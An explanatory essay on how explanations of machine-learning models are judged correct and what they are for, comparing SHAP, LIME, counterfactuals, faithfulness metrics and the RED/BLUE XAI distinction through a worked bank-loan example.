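# What makes an explanation of an AI system correct, and what such explanations are for

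## Background: what gets explained, to whom, and how explanations are scored

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain why machine-learning models behave as they do. A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure fits to data. Large models contain so many adjustable numbers that not even their developers can see by inspection how a given input leads to a given output. XAI researchers have built many methods for explaining these models, but they disagree about what would make an explanation correct and what explanations are for.

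Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan, and lends to those who score 0.60 or more. One applicant scores 0.48, the bank refuses her, and four people want an explanation. The developer wants to know which inputs the model uses, so that she can remove the unused ones and fix the faulty ones. The credit officer, who can overrule the model, wants to know whether to rely on this particular score. The regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects the bank's decisions, which nobody can determine from one application. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could change. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that two US credit laws require lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down.

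An explanation's explanandum is what it is meant to explain, and its recipient is the person who gets it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recognize three legitimate explananda: a single prediction, the whole model, and structure in the data that the model exploits. In the loan case, the applicant asks about a single prediction, and the regulator asks about the whole model. The developer may well ask about the data if she suspects that some quirk of past lending has affected the scores.

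Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, make the same point with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer needs to know how the system interpreted its sensor inputs, the passenger needs to know that the car was saving a life, and a court needs to know which rule led to the damage. They conclude that an explanation built for one of these people is useless to the others. This is slightly overstated, since a developer's finding about race would interest the regulator a great deal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make the narrower, more defensible claim that no single explanation can answer the questions of a regulator, a practitioner and a developer at once.

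### The kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance. Suppose the bank's model takes three inputs (income, existing debt, and months at the current address) and gives a typical applicant a score of 0.70. The table shows the model's score when some inputs have our applicant's values and the rest have the typical applicant's.

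| Inputs with the applicant's own values | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| income | 0.68 |
| debt | 0.53 |
| address | 0.73 |
| income and debt | 0.45 |
| income and address | 0.71 |
| debt and address | 0.56 |
| all three | 0.48 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that divides the gap between 0.70 and 0.48 among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. SHAP switches the inputs from typical to actual values one at a time, measures how much each switch changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. Switching income lowers the score by 0.02 if it comes before debt and by 0.08 if it comes after, because in this model a low income lowers the score more for someone who already owes money. Income comes before debt in half of the orders, so it gets −0.05. By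 the same arithmetic, debt gets −0.20 and address gets +0.03, and the three numbers add up to the gap of −0.22.

Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with a uniqueness proof. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) summarises the proof as showing that only one additive attribution has all of three properties: local accuracy (the numbers add up to the model's output), missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency (if a change to the model makes an input contribute more, its number does not fall). Exact calculation needs eight scores for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty, so the software approximates, commonly by assuming that the inputs are independent.

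*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is g's error in imitating the real model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The output is usually a short list of signed weights. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

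Suppose LIME uses the eight rows of the table as its copies, and a copy's weight is multiplied by a fifth for each typical value it contains. The best linear fit then gives income −0.07, debt −0.22 and address +0.03. For the same refusal, SHAP gave −0.05, −0.20 and +0.03. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP's numbers are each feature's share of the difference between the model's output for this applicant and for a typical one, while LIME's are slopes near this applicant. A reader who sees "importance −0.05" learns very little without knowing which of these it means.

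A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With typical debt and everything else unchanged, the applicant would have scored 0.71, so the bank can tell her that it would have lent to her if she had owed no more than the typical applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The statement describes how the model's score would change, but the table provides no evidence about whether paying down the debt would make her a safer borrower.

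Internal explanations describe the computation between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a neural network do, look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that together carry out one recognisable task. They also train sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reconstruct the original network's activations (the numbers its components compute for a given input) from a few active "features" out of a very large set. Researchers then label each feature by examining the inputs that activate it. These features are patterns inside the network, unlike the input features that LIME and SHAP score. For a larger loan model, an internal explanation might be that a feature labelled "missed payments" was strongly active on this application, and that switching it off raises the score.

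A language model can also supply its own written account in its chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps it produces before a final answer. If the bank had a language model assess the application, this text might list facts about her income, then her debts, and end with a recommendation against lending. The model generates these apparent reasons just as it generates the verdict, so it takes separate evidence to establish that the written steps are the ones that led to the verdict.

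*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists a few more types of explanation, including those by example and by human-level concepts. These matter less for what follows.

Attributions, counterfactuals and internal explanations are all post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a points table. If the bank scored applicants with a points table, the credit officer could redo the sum by hand. The table would be both the model and its explanation, so nobody would need to ask whether the two matched. But even simple kinds of model become unreadable when they are large enough. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that people can't follow even a linear model when hundreds of inputs contribute.

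Whether readable models are less accurate is disputed. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, hold that they generally perform worse than deep neural networks. Haufe and colleagues think the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy is misleading, because simple models are less readable than they look. They argue that a weight in a linear model has no single interpretation until we know how the inputs in the training data depend on one another. If they are right, and the argument looks sound, a points table shows what the model computes but not why debt carries the points it does.

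### Correct answers and good answers

Philosophers have long distinguished between a correct answer to a why-question and a good answer to give a particular audience. Kim (2018) draws this distinction in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, with the example of a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a scientific paper on chromosome 21. The answer is correct, but the boy learns nothing from it. Conversely, a picture of humans descending from apes is strictly speaking wrong, since humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but a child may learn more about evolution from it than from the accurate version.

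Most twentieth-century theories of scientific explanation tried to say what makes an explanation correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the explaining statements must at least be true or well confirmed and stand in the right relation to what is being explained. A bird guide's description of a species, for example, may be accurate in every detail and still explain nothing that a biologist wants explained. Defenders of these theories accepted that an answer that enlightens a physicist may baffle a layperson, but they treated this as a fact about audiences, whereas pragmatic theories include the audience in their account of explanation itself.

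Audiences sometimes seem to disagree about an explanation only because they are asking different questions. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, observed that a why-question usually asks why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose our applicant's neighbour, who has the same debt and a higher income, got a loan, and the bank lent to the applicant herself last year, when she had the same income and less debt. The answer to "why me and not my neighbour?" is her income, and the answer to "why now and not last year?" is her debt. Both answers are correct, and her interests determine which question she is asking. That much is compatible with any theory of explanation. The real disagreement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames it, is over whether an answer to a fully specified question explains as a plain matter of fact, or whether that also depends on who is asking.

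Being correct and being good for an audience can come apart badly. Imagine two letters that the bank might send. One reads, "We could not lend to you because your income is too low." The applicant earns less than most people she knows, the credit officer sees such cases every week, and both find the letter convincing. She takes extra shifts until her income is typical, applies again, and the bank refuses her again, because with typical income and her own debt the model's score is 0.56. As a claim about what would have got her the loan, the letter was false. (As a claim that income pulled her score down, the same sentence is true. Correctness is always correctness under some stated interpretation.)

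The other letter reads, "We could not lend to you because your score was 0.48 and we require 0.60." That is true, but it doesn't help her. In Besold and Uckelman's starker version, the bank replies that the algorithm "outputted a 'no'", which they compare to telling a child "Because I said so".

XAI researchers use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation seems to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how well it matches the way the model actually produces its output. The income letter is plausible, and anyone who judged it by whether it satisfied the applicant would have approved it. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people will accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

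### Criteria and metrics

A normative criterion is a standard for what an explanation ought to achieve, together with an argument for why. "An explanation should be faithful to the model" is one, and part of the argument for it is that the applicant wasted months working extra shifts. A surrogate metric is a quantity that researchers measure in place of a property they care about but cannot measure. They usually need one because, as Schuster and Boge stress, there is normally no answer key against which to check an explanation of a complex model, and if there were, nobody would need the explanation.

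Researchers therefore compute scores for explanations. A typical one is faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the attributions for a group of inputs match the change in output when those inputs are reset to a baseline. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it alongside two similar metrics and counts any increase in these scores as an improvement in explanation quality. Stefanowski's *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists other common proxies, including whether identical cases get identical explanations, whether similar cases get similar ones, and whether explanations are compact.

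A program could print "debt: 1, everything else: 0" for every applicant without consulting the bank's model. It would get top scores on all three proxies, because identical and similar cases would get the same explanation, and that explanation is very compact. Yet it would have no connection to the model it claims to explain. Serious methods can also have a gap between scores and correctness. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rule as the number of features grew. Guidotti concluded from them that high fidelity scores can be a poor guide.

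Many researchers treat removal tests as the standard measure of faithfulness. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a two-feature counterexample to the assumption that scores on these tests can serve as a proxy for correctness. Haufe and colleagues report that different faithfulness metrics rank the same methods differently, which lets a developer pick the metric on which their own method scores best.

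Metrics can still be useful, but a high score is evidence of a good explanation only once someone has argued that the score rises and falls with the property in the criterion. Sometimes an experiment can test such a link. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand more when an explanation is more correct, as XAI researchers tend to assume. They showed 200 people charts with highlighted regions that overlapped the truly decisive region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, and asked them to predict a simulated classifier's decisions. People predicted worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, so a developer who raises such an overlap from 85 to 100 per cent cannot yet claim to have improved anyone's understanding. The experimenters set the degree of correctness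 themselves, so their result does not show whether the usual metrics measure correctness.

Which property the metrics ought to track is the question on which the field divides. Researchers and philosophers have defended six answers.

1. An explanation is correct when it is faithful to the model, so that what it attributes to the model is what the model does.
2. An explanation is correct when it truly answers a question that someone has stated formally in advance, and different recipients will need different questions.
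3. Rival explanations of a model resemble rival scientific hypotheses, and researchers should choose between them by virtues such as simplicity and success on new data.
4. An explanation succeeds when its recipient comes to understand the explanandum.
5. An explanation is worth however much it improves the decisions that people make with it.
6. An explanation owes the people whom a decision affects reasons that they can examine and contest.

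## What explanations are for: questioning a model or justifying its decisions

People disagree about what makes an explanation correct partly because they want explanations for different purposes. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that XAI researchers pursue two different goals and hold back progress on both by mixing them up. They call these RED XAI (Research, Explore and Debug) and BLUE XAI (responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst in predictions and Ethical issues). The colours also come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

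| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | research on data; exploring and debugging models | responsible models, law, trust, ethics |
| When people read the explanation | mostly while training the model | mostly once the model is in use |
| Audience | developers, AI researchers, other expert users | lay users, customers, patients |
| Qualities wanted | faithful to model and data; actionable | simple and easy to understand |

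A developer at the bank who checks whether the loan model uses the applicant's address is doing RED work. The letter that tells the applicant why the bank refused her is BLUE. Biecek and Samek give the example of a hypothetical model that estimates people's risk of dying from Covid-19, so that officials can decide who gets a vaccine first. Patients and doctors want to know whether they can trust the estimate. Researchers want to extract what the model has learned about the new disease, and developers want to test and repair the model.

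### The case for RED

Biecek and Samek think the field neglects RED work. As evidence, they cite a Google Scholar search for highly cited XAI review papers from the previous year. Most of these reviews deal with trustworthiness, user rights and non-technical audiences, and only a few deal with finding faults in models. They also complain that peer reviewers often want a user study for any new method, which makes it hard to publish an advanced tool that only developers will see. They add that companies may keep their best debugging tools secret, so there may be more RED work than outsiders can see.

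This evidence is thin because Biecek and Samek describe the reviews without counting them systematically, and because reviews may well emphasise different things from the papers they cover.

They blame much of the confusion on five beliefs, all of which they call fallacies:

- *Models are either interpretable or black boxes.* Biecek and Samek say that as few as ten parameters make a model hard to analyse, and that a model people can read may still be wrong or biased.
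- *There is one best explanation method.* Methods measure different things, as SHAP and LIME did for the loan applicant, so a researcher should use several.
- *Each decision has a true explanation, which a method should approximate.* If a method highlights a region of an X-ray that misses the tumour, the method may be at fault, or the model may really be using the wrong region. (Researchers who want explanations to answer formally stated questions would not give up on true answers so quickly.)
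- *A user study is the ultimate test.* Lay people's reactions are irrelevant to a tool for developers, and inexperienced medical students are poor substitutes for expert radiologists.
- *Explanations are for users and should increase their trust.* Many users have no wish to decipher an explanation, and developers need explanations too.

The last belief does the most harm, because someone who sets out to increase trust will try to do so whether or not the model deserves it. Biecek and Samek are less dismissive of user studies than the word "fallacy" suggests. They hold that a method is good if it measurably benefits the people it is for, and measuring that benefit often requires an experiment with those people.

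Biecek and Samek use the division to answer Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. They reply that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can make a bad model look acceptable, and that high-stakes models need RED scrutiny most of all. This answers only part of her argument, because Rudin also worries that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computes. That problem affects RED explanations too, since a developer who relies on a mismatched explanation will look for the bug in the wrong place.

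Other reviewers of the field list many more groups with an interest in explanations. Biecek and Samek know this, but they stop at two because a long list does not give researchers a way of thinking that they can easily remember and apply. They accept that some uses will fit neither colour, and suggest "Purple XAI" for methods that developers and users share, with SHAP as the main example, and "Yellow XAI" for work on benchmarks and frameworks that has no stated audience.

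### What a developer's tools cannot do for the applicant

There is a stronger argument for BLUE XAI than the one Biecek and Samek give. Suppose the debt on our applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name. The model correctly computes a score of 0.48 from the wrong figure. If her real debt is typical, she should have scored 0.71 and got the loan. The developer could test the model on thousands of past cases without finding the mistake, because nothing is wrong with the model. The applicant is best placed to spot it, but she can do so only if the bank tells her that debt counted against her and how much it thinks she owes.

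Even when the fault is in the model, the developer's repair helps future applicants on average, but someone the bank has wrongly refused needs the bank to reopen her case.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, base a proposal for governing AI systems on this kind of claim. They think that nobody, including experts, can fully follow the internal workings of some deep neural networks. They focus instead on whether the people affected can challenge an outcome and trust the institutions in charge. They imagine a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons for each rejection, cites the relevant rules and sets up an appeal procedure. The algorithm is as complex as before, but applicants can now challenge a wrong decision.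 They have a moral claim to such reasons, and may also have a legal right to an explanation.

### Where the two colours mix

An applicant who appeals is questioning the model. Biecek and Samek half acknowledge this when they write that a BLUE explanation should help a citizen "accept or challenge" a decision. These are opposite aims, and only helping someone accept a decision is justification. The applicant has no technical training and reads the explanation after the model is in use, which puts her in the BLUE group. But she is trying to find a fault, so she needs an explanation that is faithful and that she can act on, which are the qualities in the RED column.

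Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, offer a better way to distinguish questioning from justifying. They say an explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. Suppose a model rejects a man's loan application because of his address, but the credit officer notices that he also has heavy debts and cites those in the letter to him. The letter may justify the refusal, but it doesn't explain it. Developers can also mistake a justification for an explanation, even when no lay user is involved. Freiesleben and König criticize papers that present images in which the model seems to use the same parts of an object as a person would, as if this showed that the explanation was right.

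Auditors also fit both colours. Biecek and Samek count auditing among the RED expert's tasks, but an auditor who examines whether the bank's model disadvantages women has a legal and ethical purpose, which is BLUE. Herrera and Calderón, who adopt the two colours, put auditors and compliance officers under RED and regulators under BLUE, although a regulator who inspects a lender may do exactly what an auditor does. In their welfare example, they credit the agency's new letters and appeal procedure to "RED XAI interventions", but elsewhere in the paper they list appeal pathways as BLUE.

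The table's most serious problem is that it asks for faithfulness only in the RED column. Biecek and Samek say that the table shows typical perspectives and that many applications involve both, but a reader could still easily conclude that a BLUE explanation may be false as long as it is simple. The bank's false letter about the applicant's income was simple, and she lost months of work because of it. A convincing false letter helps only the bank, which will get fewer complaints. Yao (2021) says in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that an explanation people can understand must still rest on an accurate diagnosis of what happened inside the model.

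Different readers need different amounts of detail. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an engineer debugging a model might demand faithfulness, while a lay person might give up some of it for a shorter explanation. But an explanation can be shorter without being false. For example, "Your debt lowered your score more than anything else" is true even though it leaves out how income and debt interact.

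These cases are hard to classify because each of the two colours combines who someone is with what she wants. Liao and colleagues describe a scheme by Suresh and colleagues (2021) that records what people know separately from their objectives, which include debugging, checking compliance with regulations, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. Under this scheme, the applicant has little technical knowledge and wants to contest a decision, while the auditor has a lot and wants to check compliance, so neither is a borderline case any longer. This is a better way of sorting people, but how well it works depends on its list of objectives.

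Liao and colleagues, for instance, leave contesting decisions out of their list of uses because they restrict it to people's immediate interactions with a system. A researcher could evaluate an explanation for every use on that list without considering the refused applicant.

### Sorting by intervention, and working back from wishes

Yao sorts explanations by what they help someone change. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds, roughly, that X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of its values. So an explanation that identifies a cause identifies something to intervene on. Yao asks whether an explanation concerns the model's mechanism or its place among people, and whether it concerns a particular case or a general pattern. This gives four kinds, here with examples from the loan case.

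| Kind | What it explains | Where to intervene | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | how the model produced a particular output | the trained model | debt pulled this score down |
| Expectation | how the model behaves in general | the model's design | more debt never raises a score |
| Explication | an output, in terms a particular person understands | the presentation | a letter the applicant can follow |
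| Role | why the model has this job | oversight and regulation | why a model makes lending decisions |

No debugging tool addresses the question in the last row. Yao compares it to asking whether the person who wrote a prescription is a doctor, rather than whether the prescription is correct. An applicant may accept that the model computed her score properly and still object that a model should not be deciding who gets a loan. Yao also compares current XAI methods to an aircraft's flight recorder. After a crash, investigators start with the recorder, then examine the pilots, the maintenance crew and the operating procedures.

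Sorting by intervention is practical because anyone who proposes an explanation has to say what it lets people change, and others can check whether it does. It suits the applicant less well than the bank, because she can alter her debt, which is not part of the system, but not the model, the letter or the regulations.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) starts from what people say they want from explanations, such as trust, fairness and accountability, and derives research tasks from these wishes. It classifies each wish by what it concerns (the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, people or institutions), what role it plays, and what kind of argument supports it. It then maps which wishes depend on which others, with trust and accountability resting on more basic properties such as faithfulness. Finally, it assesses which of these properties researchers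 can already define, formalise, implement and measure, and turns the gaps into research tasks.

One of their two worked cases is a mandatory audit before a system can go on the market, with legal compliance and informed consent as the end goals. To judge either, an auditor must first learn about the system through accessible, understandable explanations. They find that researchers can already formalise and measure faithfulness and the detection of bias, but have hardly explored how an explanation could certify that a system is robust or protects privacy. One resulting task is to work out which explanation techniques give evidence about which of these properties.

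The dependency map is useful because it rules out pursuing trust while ignoring faithfulness. The tasks are less convincing. The paper promises well-scoped units that researchers can benchmark, but "define what makes an explanation effective in an audit" is broad enough to be a research programme. The paper acknowledges that the maps depend on expert judgement, that other experts could draw different ones, and that nobody has validated the framework on a large scale.

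### What researchers and practitioners say they do

All these schemes describe purposes that explanations could have. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which purposes and tests researchers actually adopt. They argue that the field should have settled what its methods were meant to achieve before inventing them. LIME's user, for example, must choose how steeply to discount copies that differ from the original case, but nobody has said what aspect of the explanation this choice should control. In the loan example, a discount of a half instead of a fifth would have changed income from −0.07 to −0.06 and debt from −0.22 to −0.21.

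For their literature survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard irrelevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the rest. They found that 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 11 per cent formally defined their goal, 56 per cent reported testing faithfulness, and 11 per cent included user studies.

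These figures need some care:

- The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers, out of some 12,000, and agreed with 88 per cent of them. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent.
- The model recorded only what papers claimed. A paper that claimed to test faithfulness counted as doing so, however poor the test.
- About half the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter about post-hoc explanations, which are the main target of the criticism. Authors who build a readable model have less need of a faithfulness test, so the figure of 56 per cent may understate how common such tests are in post-hoc work.
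- The text dates the papers to 2023 and 2024, but the detailed results also include the 2025 edition of one conference.

Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the project, adds that a paper counted as XAI if it described itself that way. He also recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped to organise received surprisingly little work on applications, although it had asked specifically for it. The survey also found that 76 per cent of papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream benefit, which seems at odds with his experience. The figure is probably so high because the question accepted any experiment in which explanations helped with something like improving a model's performance, even if nobody outside the laboratory used them.

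The second survey asked people with experience of XAI methods about a recent project. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded the nine of 43 respondents who had used only interpretable models. The remaining 34 could give more than one purpose for the explanations. Enhancing trust was chosen by 58.8 per cent, understanding patterns in data by 58.8 per cent, debugging or improving models by 52.9 per cent, and complying with regulations by 8.8 per cent. Since 20 of the 34 chose trust and 20 chose understanding data, at least six chose both, and so had a BLUE and a RED purpose in the same project.

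When asked about difficulties, 44.1 per cent of respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Five had not evaluated correctness and assumed their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. An explanation of a faulty model ought to clash with expectations, so this assumption would hide the cases that someone debugging the model is looking for. More respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4 per cent).

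Still, about three quarters of respondents said XAI methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been keener to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also small, and 70.6 per cent of respondents worked in universities, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

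Neither survey supports Biecek and Samek's claim of neglect very well. At these conferences, 89 per cent of the papers got in without a user study, which would be hard to explain if reviewers routinely insisted on one. Among the practitioners, 61.8 per cent had meant their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and only 29.4 per cent for non-experts. The researchers in these samples spend much of their time on methods for people like themselves, though review authors may write mostly about lay users.

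Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three objections to their call for foundations. One is that it is too early to build them, because many current methods are so badly broken that researchers should throw them out and try others. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, which future methods will also need, rather than theorems about existing methods. Another is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now. They answer that neglecting principles is short-sighted and leads to wasted effort. That may be right, but they offer little evidence for it, and their own respondents mostly reported benefits from informal use.

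The last objection is that deep learning succeeded by trying things first and leaving theory for later. The reply, which is the best of the three, is that deep-learning researchers could see they were making progress because their models made better predictions on shared benchmarks. XAI researchers have no comparable signal, so they can produce methods for years without knowing whether the new ones are better.

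The paper ends with a checklist. Authors should define their aim precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the aim, describe a real use, and evaluate the method with people in the intended setting. Srinivas admits that his and his co-authors' papers do not always meet these criteria.

### Methods without a purpose

The checklist presents research on counterfactual explanations as a model of precision because researchers in that field state exactly what they are looking for, which is the smallest feasible change that would reverse the decision. Freiesleben and König show that even this definition doesn't settle what the explanation is for. Suppose the bank's model also used age. If the applicant wants to know how to get a loan next time, her counterfactual should leave out age, because she cannot become younger. If she wants to contest the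 refusal, "you would have got the loan if you had been ten years younger" could be the most important thing the bank tells her. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for both purposes. An algorithm that leaves out everything she cannot change will help her with the next application but may omit the evidence she needs to contest the refusal.

Freiesleben and König object more broadly to methods that have no clear purpose. They describe a typical paper, with slight exaggeration. It says that models are black boxes, mentions trust or debugging, presents some theorems and software, shows images that look the way everyone would expect, and reports that its method beats rivals on a benchmark invented for the paper. Often the rival methods were designed for something else. They ask that every method serve at least one purpose and that its inventors show how.

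One argument for stating a method's purpose, even if science can pursue knowledge for its own sake, is that researchers have no accepted definition of an explanation, so only a purpose connects a method to the world. Once researchers fix the purpose, they can work out how to test the method. They can test a debugging tool by studying whether developers find it helpful in debugging their models. If a method is meant to reveal something about the process behind the data, they can run a simulation in which they already know the answer.

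But purpose cannot be the only standard for an explanation. A bank that wants fewer complaints has a definite purpose, and it could measure how well the false letter about income achieves it. Freiesleben and König would reject that letter because they dismiss explanations that serve a morally questionable purpose and require explanations to be faithful to the process that produced the decision.

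## First view: a correct explanation is faithful to the model

On the first view, an explanation is correct if it matches how the model produces its output, and incorrect if it doesn't. For example, when a bank tells an applicant that her debt counted against her more than her income did, it makes a claim about its model, and that claim is true or false whatever she thinks of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that many researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she takes to show the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst she could get, because nothing about it would make her suspicious.

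They also imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users do better at their task because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights. But the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers, so an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful.

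Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who do not know how the model works can judge only plausibility. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people have marked as correct, since a model may reach its output in a way no person would. This is a little too strict, because researchers can run an explanation method on a readable model, whose workings they know, and see whether the method recovers them. *Unifying VXAI* found 12 publications that propose checks of this kind. Success on a small readable model is only weak evidence that the method works on a large opaque one.

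The central difficulty with this view is that there is no agreed account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That is false in general, since one program might calculate the eight scores in the loan table from a formula while another looks them up in a stored list. A test that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these programs. Most of the tests below work this way, so they check whether an explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour. Testing a claim about the model's internal mechanism, such as a circuit, requires experiments on the model's internals.

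### Removing inputs

The most common tests remove inputs and measure how the output changes. A researcher ranks the inputs by their attributions, replaces the top one with a neutral value, and runs the model again. She then replaces the next one as well, and so on down the list. If the ranking is right, the early replacements should change the output a great deal.

The bank refused our applicant, who scored 0.48. "Removing" an input can mean resetting it to the typical applicant's value, and removing the inputs that counted against her should raise her score.

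| Order of removal | Score after one removal | after two | after three | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt, income, address | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| income, debt, address | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| address, income, debt | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

SHAP's attributions (debt −0.20, income −0.05, address +0.03) rank the inputs in the order of the top row, which does best. LIME's attributions (−0.22, −0.07, +0.03) give the same ranking, and the test uses only the ranking, so they get the same result.

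Faithfulness correlation uses the numbers too. Resetting income alone raises the score by 0.08, resetting debt alone raises it by 0.23, and resetting address alone lowers it by 0.03. The correlation between these effects and the attributions is 0.996 for SHAP and above 0.999 for LIME. But correlation ignores scale. If a faulty program multiplied SHAP's numbers by ten, it would attribute −2.00 to debt even though the score only ranges from 0 to 1, and the correlation would still be 0.996. Another metric, infidelity, detects this error because it averages the squared gaps between predicted and actual changes. On these resets, infidelity is 0.0006 for SHAP and about 1.13 for the faulty program.

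Resetting one input at a time does not measure a Shapley share, so LIME's small advantage over SHAP does not mean that SHAP's values are wrong.

Removal tests can mislead in at least three ways.

**Strange inputs.** Replacing some inputs while keeping others can produce a case unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey squares or a loan applicant with almost no income and a very large mortgage. The output may then change because the case is unusual rather than because the replaced input mattered.

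The researcher has to choose the **baseline**, the neutral value that replaces each input. Suppose they use the values of the neighbour who has the same debt as our applicant. Resetting debt then changes nothing, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline will conclude that debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

**Redundant inputs.** Suppose the bank's files record her debt twice, and the model penalises her if either figure is high. Resetting one figure leaves the penalty in place, so a test that resets inputs one at a time shows no effect from either, even though resetting both removes the penalty.

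Removal tests can also reward suppressor variables, a problem that matters most to defenders of the second view.

### Retraining and randomising

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that deals with strange inputs. The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the inputs for every case in the data, deletes the top-ranked share, and trains a new model on what is left. If the method found the important inputs, the new model should be much less accurate than the original. The new model is trained on data with these gaps, so its accuracy does not fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar.

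However, retraining tests a different model from the one being explained. If the model at the bank that records debt twice uses only the first figure, a faithful method will name that figure. When the researcher deletes it and retrains, the new model learns to use the second figure and accuracy stays the same, so the faithful method fails the test. Retraining shows whether an input carries information that the other inputs lack, which is a fact about the data.

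Redundancy can also change which explanation is faithful from one training run to the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that importance rankings were unstable under retraining with a new random seed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also prove that when inputs are strongly related, no method can rank every pair of inputs, be faithful to each model, and give the same ranking after retraining. The reason is that if one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on debt, a method that is faithful to both has to reverse its ranking. Each ranking can still be faithful to its own model, but a regulator can learn little from it about how the bank will lend after the next update.

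In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanations by deliberately damaging the model. A saliency map marks the pixels important to an image classifier. They overwrote the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the network loses what it learned.

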